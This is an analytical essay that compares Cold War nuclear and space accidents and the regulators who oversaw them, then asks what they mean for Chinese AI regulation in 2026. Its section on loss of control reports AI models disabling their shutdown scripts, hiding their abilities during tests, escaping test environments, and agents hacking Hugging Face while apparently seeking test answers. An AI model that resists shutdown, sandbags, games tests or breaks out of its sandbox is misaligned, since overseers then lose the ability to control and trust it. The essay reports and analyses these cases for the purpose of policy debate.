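The successor states paid most of the later costs. Belarus, which had no nuclear power plant, received more fallout than any other republic. It spent about 22 percent of its government budget on Chernobyl in 1991 and still spent 6 percent in 2002. The Belarusian government estimates its losses over thirty years at $235 billion, including lost production. Like Josephson's estimate of $700 billion, this figure measures the accident's cost to society, not to the Soviet treasury.

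### Did Chernobyl bring down the Soviet Union?

In a 2006 essay for the accident's twentieth anniversary, Gorbachev wrote that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, "even more than my launch of perestroika", his program of economic and political reform. He argued mainly that the accident showed how much the system hid, and made freedom of expression so urgent that the old order could not continue.

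Later events give this some support. Environmental protest was one of the first kinds of mass politics the authorities tolerated, and it often turned into nationalism. In September 1988 thousands of Lithuanians joined hands around the RBMK plant at Ignalina, and the movement behind the protest led Lithuania to declare independence in 1990. In Ukraine, anger about the Chernobyl accident and the cover-up helped discredit rule from Moscow.

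Gorbachev had a reason to blame Chernobyl for the Soviet collapse, since doing so took blame off his own reforms. Other causes were at least as powerful. World oil prices fell by more than half in early 1986, and the economist Yegor Gaidar, who later ran Russia's first post-Soviet economic reforms, estimated that this cost the Soviet Union about $20 billion a year. At the official exchange rate, one year of that loss exceeded the direct spending on Chernobyl from 1986 to 1989. The anti-alcohol campaign cost the budget tens of billions of rubles in lost taxes. Lithuanians, Latvians and Estonians wanted independence because the Soviet Union had annexed their countries in 1940, and they would have wanted it without Chernobyl.

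Chernobyl could have hastened the Soviet collapse by a year or two without being a main cause, but there is no good way to measure this. Even if Gorbachev was right, the political damage came largely from what the accident revealed about the government, and Stalin's Soviet Union could probably have survived the same explosion. His claim is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems for the view that such accidents are costly. It suggests that they are politically dangerous to a state that has begun to let people talk about them.

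### Who paid, and when the state noticed

The Soviet state reacted quickly when an accident threatened people it needed. In the months after the 1957 explosion, Brown writes, three thousand of Mayak's employees quit. Managers spent 11 million rubles persuading residents that the closed city was safe, and they barred contaminated vehicles, soldiers and temporary clean-up workers from entering. The departures stopped, and some who had left asked to come back because shops outside were empty. By contrast, most of the villagers the state eventually moved waited at least eight months.

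The plant's use of soldiers shows how it avoided accounting for the harm. According to Василенко and colleagues, about 20,000 military and civilian builders took part in the clean-up. Civilians who reached the limit of 25 roentgens moved to jobs away from the contamination, but conscripts who reached it left the army, went home and were replaced. The same study reports only a few cases of chronic radiation sickness among clean-up workers, but it counts only workers whom doctors followed in the closed city. Batorshin and Mokrov say that no worker or resident became ill. In 1990 there was still no health register covering everyone living along the trace.

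Mayak had treated its own staff much the same way when the need for plutonium was most urgent. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, counts 17,245 workers who received excessive radiation doses between 1948 and 1958. During those years, Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and the plant kept meeting those demands.

The endurance view is right that a state able to push the harm from accidents onto its citizens may hardly feel it during a race. Neither Mayak nor the R-16 accident set the Soviet Union back against the United States by more than a few months on one weapon. The accidents hurt the Soviet leadership only in the late 1980s, when people could protest.

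But the race argument also depends on safety measures causing long delays, and at Mayak and Baikonur they would not have. Restoring the cooling would have meant losing at most a few weeks' plutonium production, and standing down the R-16 would have delayed the program about as long as the explosion did. At Chernobyl, new control rods and richer fuel would have reduced the danger for a small rise in the price of electricity. In all these cases, the Soviet Union gained little or no speed by taking the risks that killed people.

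If an independent regulator had rejected the RBMK altogether, rather than insisting on better control rods, the Soviet Union would have had to burn more of the oil and gas it wanted to export, or wait years for other reactors. In April 1986 the country had 15 large RBMKs, which supplied about half of its nuclear power and some 5 percent of all its electricity. Anyone who thinks a regulator would have refused the design has to take those economic losses into account.

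## Whether outside regulation made the American programs safer

The United States competed in the same nuclear and space races with much the same technology, and people tend to assume that its safety record was better because it had regulators. If the American record was just as bad, the Soviet accidents are poor evidence for outside regulation. American regulators had power over some hazardous programs and none over others, so the assumption can be tested. If they prevented accidents, the American record should be good where they had power and about as bad as the Soviet one where they did not.

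### Who supervised the American programs

For much of the Cold War, American supervision resembled the Soviet kind. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, regulated itself, and Congress kept that arrangement when it created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC, which was still making weapons, the job of both promoting the industry and protecting the public from it.

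Members of the Atomic Energy Commission worried about falling behind. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a 1953 speech in which Commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union. Two years later another commissioner, Willard Libby, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reservations. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld the panel's report from Congress and the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman attended the groundbreaking while his staff were still reviewing the application, and the commission then issued a conditional permit. In 1966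 a metal plate that engineers had added as an extra safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the reactor's fuel melted. Charles Perrow had this kind of accident in mind when he warned against adding more and more safety devices.

In 1957, Congress responded to the Fermi dispute by requiring the panel to review every power reactor and the AEC to hold public hearings, which Soviet citizens did not have. According to *DNFSB*, a Library of Congress history of the board that oversees the weapons plants, the panel also called for sealed containment buildings around commercial reactors but accepted large military reactors without them. Written rules followed in the 1960s, and the AEC could suspend a license or refuse to renew it.

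By the early 1970s the AEC had lost the public's trust. Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained that it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Part of the motive was speed, since President Richard Nixon had asked Congress after the Arab oil embargo for an agency that would license plants faster.

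The weapons plants went on supervising themselves. The companies that ran them tended to treat the safety orders in their contracts as goals to reach eventually. An AEC panel warned in 1948 that storing waste in tanks for decades would present "the gravest of problems", but the AEC was free to ignore it. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 but gave it no power to stop work. Policymakers applied the race argument to weapons, fearing that strict regulation would delay production and amount to "unilateral disarmament". The board itself later agreed that delay from outside regulation could harm national security. It still had influence because the energy secretary had to answer its advice, and secretaries accepted every formal recommendation in its first twenty years.

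NASA had no outside safety regulator either. An Air Force officer at Cape Canaveral could destroy a rocket that strayed toward a town, but nobody outside NASA decided whether a spacecraft was fit to carry a crew.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and the resulting pressure held the inner hatch shut. The men were unconscious within moments. The NASA review board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* says the organizations planning the test failed to identify it as hazardous, so no fire or medical team was standing by.

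On 23 April Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1, the first Soyuz to carry a cosmonaut. One of its two solar panels failed to open, and an orientation sensor did not work. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* uses flight transcripts and officials' diaries to reconstruct what followed. Controllers canceled the launch of a second spacecraft that was supposed to dock with Komarov's. He lined up Soyuz 1 for descent by hand, using a procedure he had never trained for. The main parachute then jammed in its container, and the reserve tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled out the main one. Soyuz 1 hit the ground at about 40 meters a second.

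| | Apollo 1 | Soyuz 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known defects | 113 significant engineering changes outstanding at delivery, chronic coolant leaks | At least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, no fully successful test flight |
| Schedule pressure | Launch planned for 21 February, Moon landing due by the end of the decade | May Day, the Revolution's fiftieth anniversary, no piloted flight for two years |
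| Cause of death | Asphyxia from toxic gases | Impact with the ground |
| Inquiry | A board appointed by NASA, then hearings in Congress | A government commission under Dmitry Ustinov, the Party's overseer of the space program |
| Publicity | Early findings within a week, full report on sale | An inaccurate announcement after 12 hours, details secret for decades |
| Next piloted flight | Apollo 7, 11 October 1968, after 20 months | Soyuz 3, 26 October 1968, after 18 months |

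Both programs had enough information to avoid their accidents. In 1964 Frank Hendel, a scientist at the company building Apollo, wrote that pure oxygen was a particular fire hazard at launch, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* records that a Senate committee blamed the agency's overconfidence. After the accident, engineers closely reproduced the fire in a full-scale model. An outside inspector could have asked for that test beforehand, and for a test of the salts at Mayak.

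At Baikonur, three senior men objected to the Soyuz launch at different stages and lost the vote each time. None of them suspected the parachute, and at least four drop tests had not revealed its fault. An inspector would probably have missed it too, but could have insisted that an unpiloted Soyuz first complete a successful flight. That would very likely have exposed the fault, because according to the official explanation the parachute jammed only when the cabin held its pressure. The one test capsule that had come down by parachute had a hole in its bottom, so it could not hold pressure.

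Another unpiloted Soyuz had blown up on the pad in December 1966, killing three men. RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse* reports that a test three days earlier had revealed the fire hazard, but the launch deadline left no time to analyze it. Pressure came from Komarov himself as well as from the Kremlin. According to Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, notes by Vasily Mishin, whose bureau designed Soyuz, show Komarov pushing to move on to piloted flights.

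Neither inquiry was independent. A NASA center director led the Apollo board, and most of its members worked for the agency. Ustinov, who led the Soyuz inquiry, had reportedly pushed for the launch. The Americans were much more open, although NASA's Houston center told its staff not to discuss the fire even with neighbors, according to Apollo Explorer. In the Senate hearings, Walter Mondale brought out a harsh 1965 NASA review of the main Apollo contractor, which the agency had not volunteered.

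Soviet engineers privately theorized that factory workers had baked the capsule's heat shield without covering the parachute container, which left the container's inside sticky. According to The Space Review, the official finding never included this theory. The chief parachute designer lost his job, although under this theory his organization was not at fault.

Both countries fixed their spacecraft and resumed crewed flights in the same month. The United States landed on the Moon nine months after Apollo 7, winning the race despite its 20-month pause. This only modestly supports the idea that a country can pause without losing a race, because the Soviet Union had also paused and NASA kept flying unpiloted rockets in the meantime.

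From the 1970s on, American spaceflight was no safer for its crews than Soviet spaceflight. Three cosmonauts died in 1971 when their Soyuz lost its air, and NASA lost seven astronauts on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and seven more on Columbia in 2003. The shuttle carried far more people, so the risk per seat was roughly the same in both countries. The Challenger inquiry found that NASA's safety staff answered to the managers whose work they checked, an arrangement the IAEA's advisers warn against.

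The Soviet record was worse for people on the ground, but the US Air Force, which also supervised its own missiles, had an accident similar to the R-16 disaster. In August 1965, a fire in a Titan II missile silo near Searcy, Arkansas, killed 53 workers. They were renovating the silo, with welding under way, while the missile was still inside and loaded with hypergolic propellants.

### Windscale and Mayak

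Windscale's two air-cooled graphite reactors made plutonium for British bombs, as Mayak's did for Soviet ones, and by 1957 the government also wanted tritium for a hydrogen bomb. That October, fuel in one reactor caught fire while operators were heating the graphite, a routine treatment. They had too few instruments to tell how hot the core was. Filters on the chimney caught much of the radioactivity. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and other engineers had mocked them as his folly. Both reactors closed permanently after the fire.

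The Atomic Energy Authority ran the plant and appointed the inquiry into the accident. The inquiry's chairman, William Penney, directed the Authority's weapons laboratory. According to Hansard (1957), the record of Parliament, the other three members were the deputy director of the Authority's research establishment and two of the Authority's engineering consultants. One member of Parliament asked for an independent committee. Penney's group heard 37 people in nine days, and the prime minister withheld its full report. On 8 November he told Parliament that the accident had no bearing on the safety of the power stations then being built.

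The British inquiry into the 1957 Windscale fire was not very different from Brezhnev's commission at Baikonur, but the government also published a summary of the findings, and the industrialist Alexander Fleck led three further committees. By July 1958, according to Hansard (1958), the Atomic Energy Authority was strengthening its safety branch and the government was preparing a law on licensing and inspection. Parliament passed the law in 1959, and a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate followed. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* attributes both to the fire. *UKAEA's first 50 years*, in the same magazine, says an inspectorate had already been proposed and the fire only hastened it.

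The 1959 law exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, so the new inspectors licensed only the civilian power stations. The Authority continued to supervise its own safety at Windscale, where the fire had occurred, until a separate company took over the site in 1971 and the inspectors gained power over it.

The Soviet Union repaired its waste tanks but left supervision mostly unchanged. The nuclear safety units it created in 1958 belonged to institutes that designed reactors, and nothing published so far describes a new law on waste or an outside inspector at Mayak.

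The two countries therefore treated their plutonium plants in much the same way. Britain went further only with civilian power, and did so 24 years before the Soviet Union. No British power station has since had an accident on the scale of Windscale, though Britain has had few reactors from which to judge its inspectorate.

### Three Mile Island, an accident under an independent regulator

The NRC had existed for four years when a reactor it had licensed thirteen months earlier melted down. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the core. The control room instruments did not make the leak clear. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators reduced the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

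A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant of related design in Ohio. Operators there had also cut the emergency cooling, but somebody noticed the open valve in time. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his agency about the incident for more than a year and took his concerns to two of its commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident. The operators at Three Mile Island never got the warning. Soviet operators had also gone unwarned after the Leningrad accident of 1975, but in the American case an independent regulator with legal powers was responsible for the failure.

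The accident at Three Mile Island had far less serious results than Chernobyl. The reactor contained 66 million curies of iodine-131, and less than 20 curies escaped, according to Walker and Wellock. Chernobyl released around 50 million. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer near Three Mile Island that researchers could attribute to the accident. The containment building held even though the people in charge had misunderstood what was happening. The regulator added to the confusion by warning that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, when there was too little oxygen inside for that. About 144,000 people left their homes.

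President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of outsiders under John Kemeny, a mathematician and college president. Its report that October criticized both the NRC and the plant's owner. The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses until February 1980 and issued the first for full power that August. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, tightened operator training and required evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. The industry founded its own institute to spread lessons from one plant to the others, which nobody had done properly for the RBMKs. Plant owners complained that the stricter standards distracted them, according to EIRP (2026), an American energy policy group. But over the next nine years the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors.

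The weapons plants, which the NRC did not regulate, learned much less. A 1981 review for the Energy Department found that the department had made only isolated corrections at its own reactors, and that its operator training requirements lagged behind those of commercial plants. This was partly because the government wanted more warheads in the early 1980s, so the plants postponed maintenance and repairs.

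### Which differences explain the records

The best evidence for regulators comes from inside the United States, where commercial reactors and weapons plants shared a government, a scientific community and much of their technology, but only the commercial reactors needed licenses. As far as researchers can tell, radiation from a licensed American power reactor has never killed anyone. In January 1961, an accident at a small Army reactor in Idaho, which belonged to the AEC and had no license, killed its three operators after one of them pulled the central control rod too far. The design allowed a single rod to set off a runaway reaction, and the rods had a history of sticking. The Hanford plutonium plant released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 into the air, mostly in the 1940s, and the public learned of it only in 1986.

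Hanford's N Reactor was the American reactor most like an RBMK. It used graphite and water, made both plutonium and electricity, and had no sealed containment. It lacked the RBMK's worst fault, because steam did not strengthen its reaction. After Chernobyl, NRC staff concluded that the rules for commercial reactors needed no immediate change, but the Energy Department shut the N Reactor in January 1987 for safety improvements and never restarted it. By 1989 all the department's major production plants had closed for safety reasons. Congress had exempted them from outside regulation so that they could keep producing, but self-supervision led to their closure anyway. The end of the Cold War made the stoppage harmless, though it could have been serious in 1960.

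This comparison is imperfect because making plutonium is dirtier work than making electricity, Hanford did its worst damage when everyone's standards were low, and most commercial plants were newer.

Three Mile Island did so little harm because its reactor had a containment building, whereas the Soviet RBMK had none that could withstand a rupture of the reactor. But American commercial reactors had containment partly because the safety panel asked for it in the 1950s, when the panel could only advise and the AEC was still promoting the industry. The NRC inherited that protection. This history supports having outside experts whom builders must take seriously, but it is weaker evidence on whether the licensing agency must be wholly separate. American utilities also risked ruin from an accident, and many hesitated to invest in reactors until Congress limited their liability in 1957.

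Courts and the press mattered too. Opponents of nuclear plants used the AEC's hearings to question reactor designs in public, and a federal court ruled against the agency on environmental reviews in 1971. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that if American nuclear regulators ever had a strong safety culture, it began with the protest movements. In 1984, before any safety regulator oversaw the Y-12 weapons plant, a judge in Tennessee ruled that hazardous waste law applied to the plant, which had lost 2.4 million pounds of mercury. On this point the symptom view is right, since Soviet citizens could not sue Minsredmash.

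In 2011 Japan had free elections, courts and a free press, but its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. That March, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operating company, which had put off protecting the plant against large tsunamis. Political freedom without an independent regulator was evidently not enough to prevent the accident.

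Money is a weaker explanation for the difference in safety. The United States could more easily afford containment buildings, and its factories could make the heavy steel vessels that Soviet industry struggled to produce. But the R-16 and Soyuz 1 programs needed time more than money, and NASA's budget did not prevent the Apollo fire.

Regulation did slow American nuclear power. Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, took four years from application to operating license and cost $39 million. Seabrook in New Hampshire took 17 years, ending in 1990, and cost more than $6 billion. Per unit of capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much, or five times after inflation. Walker and Wellock attribute the added time and cost to a combination of technical, administrative and political changes, including the refusal of Massachusetts to help plan an evacuation. Seabrook is fair evidence for the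 endurance view, but a good part of its delay came from lawsuits and state politics, which China's developers would not face and a narrower American rule could avoid.

Luck affected the accident records of both countries. If the solar panel on Komarov's Soyuz 1 had opened, three more cosmonauts would have launched the next day in a spacecraft with the same parachute fault, and all four would most likely have died. Luck probably also helped keep Hanford's tanks of ferrocyanide and nitrate from getting hot enough to explode.

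There are too few cases to measure how much an independent regulator improves safety. By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had each had one major meltdown at a large power reactor, so their accident counts don't differ, though the Soviet meltdown released far more radioactive material. A study of many countries could also count near misses, but a good inspectorate finds and reports more of them, so its country could look less safe than a country that kept them secret.

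## Whether the Soviet record applies to China and its AI rules

The Soviet accidents bear on American AI policy only if China supervises AI much as the Soviet Union supervised its reactors and missiles. Some people who see that resemblance expect China to move faster and win, while others expect it to move faster and have a catastrophe. Both groups assume that Chinese developers face few restraints. In late 2026, those developers faced substantial restraints on what their products could tell the public, but few that addressed the accidents that worry AI researchers most.

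### Which Chinese AI rules bind

China still had no national AI law in November 2026, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin. Most of its binding AI rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

| Document | Since | Force | Main subject |
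|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Banned content, training data, filing of services |
| Labeling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Visible and embedded marks on AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Binding, but its AI article gives developers no duties | Network security |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Guidance | Detecting and stopping improper behavior by agents |
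| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary | Nearly every AI risk, including loss of human control |

The most important rules are the 2023 measures, which the CAC issued with the agreement of six other bodies, including the police and the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), according to the State Council's gazette. They cover chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public in China. Article 2 exempts companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public there. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "socialist core values" and bans content that incites people to subvert state power.

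A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people must also file it with the CAC, which gives the regulator power over its release. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models with batches of questions and visiting company offices to audit them. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted 1,245 services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to its latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on models already filed.

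Companies use a national safety standard to prepare for this review. Its 2024 version listed 31 risks, beginning with violations of socialist core values. The list did not include a model escaping its operators' control. The standard also called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse. The final version is stricter in areas such as personal data in training sets. However, in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts "given the cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

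The amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for the most serious network failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Its new article on AI mostly commits the state to supporting research and strengthening safety supervision.

The CAC does enforce its rules. In April 2026 it began a campaign that removed more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase, according to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), a report on a state news site. Officials looked for weak safety reviews, missing labels and models that companies had not filed. The second phase targeted false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent material and harm to minors. By September officials had deleted 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

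Large companies do not appear to be exempt. According to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI, both owned by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, over labeling. The CAC has also published a case about a business that resold access to large models, according to HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*.

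The penalties in the 2023 measures are mild. A draft included fines and the power to end a service permanently. According to *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a briefing by the accounting firm PwC, the final text dropped both, and officials now prefer to order corrections first and suspend a service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang note that the measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. The measures are binding, but a company can follow all of them and still build a system that nobody can control.

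### Loss of control

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In its safety framework of September 2024, the CAC would not rule out that a future AI might replicate itself, acquire resources and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

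TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) reports real cases in which some models altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some hid their abilities when they detected a test, and others broke out of their test environments into outside systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of this improvement might escape human control.

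TC260 is a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, and companies helped it draft the framework. The framework calls innovation the "first priority" and aims to build consensus, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. In this it resembles the Kurchatov Institute's 1983 letter about the RBMK's control rods, which accurately warned of a danger but went to people who had no duty to act on it. Unlike the letter, the framework is public and was also published in English.

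The guidelines on agents are more specific. Under them, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should make the final decisions. But The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, although Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors.

The language has since become stronger. On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. The essay says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Caixin reported that two weeks earlier Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, had promised to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and to create safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

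These statements make a binding rule on loss of control more likely, but they have not produced one. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. The justice minister promised faster work on the law in March 2026, as did the NDRC in July and November. The NDRC's spokesman said in July that AI should be a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. The NDRC's main job is economic growth, so its promises are little evidence of who would enforce such a law or whether that body could stop a company's research.

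### Two arguments from 2023

Drexel and Kelley opened their Foreign Affairs article of 30 May 2023 with Chernobyl. They wrote that few people early in the Cold War could have guessed that its worst nuclear catastrophe would happen at an obscure power station. The arms race had drawn attention away from simple safety failures. They thought that worry about AI weapons could likewise distract people from AI accidents, and that the danger was greatest in China.

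Kelley gave their reasons in Webster's interview. About four in five Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35 percent of Americans. She attributed this optimism to a loose safety culture, a drive to do what Americans would not, and the state's habit of making people forget disasters. Drexel added the case of He Jiankui, a scientist who created gene-edited babies.

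Opinion polls are poor evidence, since the public does not train models. He Jiankui's case is weak evidence too, because a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China then made such experiments a crime. Kelley's best evidence is that officials harassed, detained or discredited people who raised the alarm about HIV in the blood supply in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and COVID. Officials who treat doctors this way may also never hear a warning from an engineer at an AI company, much as staff at other Soviet plants never learned what had gone wrong near Leningrad.

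Drexel and Kelley wanted to limit China's access to advanced chips and watch its laboratories, and Kelley wanted democracies to build "responsible safety frameworks". They did not conclude that the United States should regulate less, so someone who uses their picture of a reckless China to oppose American rules needs a separate argument for that position.

Three days after their article, Foreign Affairs published the opposing case, *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess* (2023), by Helen Toner of Georgetown University, the researcher and investor Jenny Xiao, and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. They argued that American rules would not cause the United States to lose its lead, because Chinese language models were two or three years behind and relied heavily on foreign research and chips. Chinese developers also already faced strict regulation, including the draft generative AI measures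 and the censorship that came with them.

The claim about the technology now looks outdated. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth of 189 models in one independent comparison, according to Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so anyone can download and run them. American officials now estimate that the US lead is a matter of months.

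The claim about regulation has held up better. In the Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) calls China's AI rules burdensome and says that using the country as a bogeyman "is no longer a convincing excuse for inaction" in Washington.

However, Ding finds in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it, and he names regulatory obstacles as one reason. If rules slow the adoption of AI in China, they could slow it in the United States too. They would not necessarily slow the research that produces new models, and people who make the race argument worry most about research.

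### How China differs from the Soviet Union

| | Soviet nuclear and missile programs | Chinese AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on paper | None for waste tanks, sound but late ones for reactors | Many for public services, none that binds on loss of control |
| Enforcement | Citations, but no power to close a reactor | Products removed by the thousand, services refused or suspended |
| Independence from producers | Nuclear safety inspectors inside Minsredmash until the 1980s | A regulator that builds no models |
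| Independence from the Party | None | None |
| Disclosure | Accidents hidden for years or decades | Public lists of services and penalties, but serious incidents go to the authorities |
| Producers | One ministry for reactors and plutonium | Competing companies with nearly 1,000 models |
| What inspectors look for | Radiation doses, pressure vessels and, inside the ministry, reactor physics | Mostly political content, fraud and harm to minors |

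The most important difference is that Chinese companies compete. A Soviet inspector could not have closed the RBMK reactors without leaving part of the country short of electricity, but the CAC can pull one chatbot from the market and users will still have more than a thousand other services. Competitors also have a reason to report each other's violations. But competition rewards haste too, and Minsredmash cut corners even without that pressure.

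The CAC is separate from the companies it regulates, and in that respect it is closer to the IAEA's idea of a regulator than anything the Soviet Union had before 1983. But it is not independent of the Party leadership, which wants Chinese AI to succeed. The government's AI fund alone has 60 billion yuan, and some of the bodies that approved the 2023 measures also promote the industry. If the leadership decided that a dangerous model was vital to the country, the CAC could not appeal to anyone else.

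A one-party state can have a competent safety regulator. China has had a nuclear safety administration since 1984, which is now part of the environment ministry and separate from the companies that build reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half. China then resumed building and has had no major reactor accident. This is the best evidence against applying the symptom view to China, because the administration works in a system with censorship and no free elections.

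As with Soviet reactors, outside officials in China do not check the most dangerous part of AI. The CAC's reviewers can test whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers about politics, but they have no comparable test for whether an agent would escape from the computer it runs on, and no binding rule against releasing one that might.

The research exemption makes this worse. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some safeguards turned down. The agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, says they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Had this happened at a Chinese company, the 2023 measures would not have covered the test, because the company was not offering the model to the public. Laws against hacking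 would have applied, but only after the break-in.

China's record on disclosure is mixed. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The authorities could then warn other companies, but no rule requires them to tell the public.

The United States can more credibly claim to have secrecy laws that protect critics than binding federal rules on AI. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. California goes further, with a law in force since January 2026 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties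 of up to $1 million. The law is modest, but unlike China's rules it is aimed directly at catastrophic accidents.

### The Intelsat 708 rocket and the Wenzhou trains

Chinese accidents are better evidence than Soviet ones of how the Chinese state behaves after a technical failure. On 15 February 1996, the first Long March 3B rocket to fly tipped over just after leaving the pad at Xichang, in Sichuan province. It hit a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying Intelsat 708, an American-built communications satellite. The official toll was 6 dead and 57 injured.

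Foreign engineers saw flattened buildings near the launch center and suspected many more deaths. Chen Lan, who writes about Chinese spaceflight, later argued in The Space Review that residents had left the nearest village before the launch. If so, hundreds of deaths are unlikely, and the launch center enforced the kind of safety rule that Marshal Nedelin had ignored.

Chinese engineers traced the crash to one part of the rocket's guidance platform. Insurers wanted outside experts to check this before the next commercial launch, so Loral, the satellite's maker, led a committee of Western engineers. The committee doubted the explanation and suggested looking at another part of the platform, where the Chinese investigators eventually found the fault. Long March rockets then flew 75 times without a failure from October 1996 to April 2009.

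The insurers withheld something China's launch program needed until outsiders had checked its explanation, which nobody outside the Soviet missile program could have done at Baikonur. They had this power only because China wanted to sell launches abroad, and it did not last. Loral had shared the committee's findings without an export license and later paid $14 million to settle the case. In 1998 Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports, which ended most of China's business with American-built satellites. Foreign customers may have less power over Chinese AI companies, because a company that gives away its model weights has no launch for an insurer to delay.

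The train collision near Wenzhou, in eastern China, is closer to the Soviet cases, because the Ministry of Railways built the lines, ran the trains and checked their safety. On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train hit the back of another on a viaduct, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signaling equipment, and a design fault kept it showing a green light. The official inquiry found that the ministry had let the equipment into service without proper review, much as Soviet supervisors had approved the RBMK.

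Workers buried parts of the wreckage within a day, and people posted photographs of this on Weibo, China's largest microblog. Propaganda officials soon told newspapers to stop their own reporting, but public anger had already reached the leadership. The government removed railway officials from the inquiry, cut train speeds and suspended approval of new lines. That December it published a report that held 54 people responsible. In March 2013 it abolished the ministry, giving train operations to a state company and safety supervision to a new National Railway Administration.

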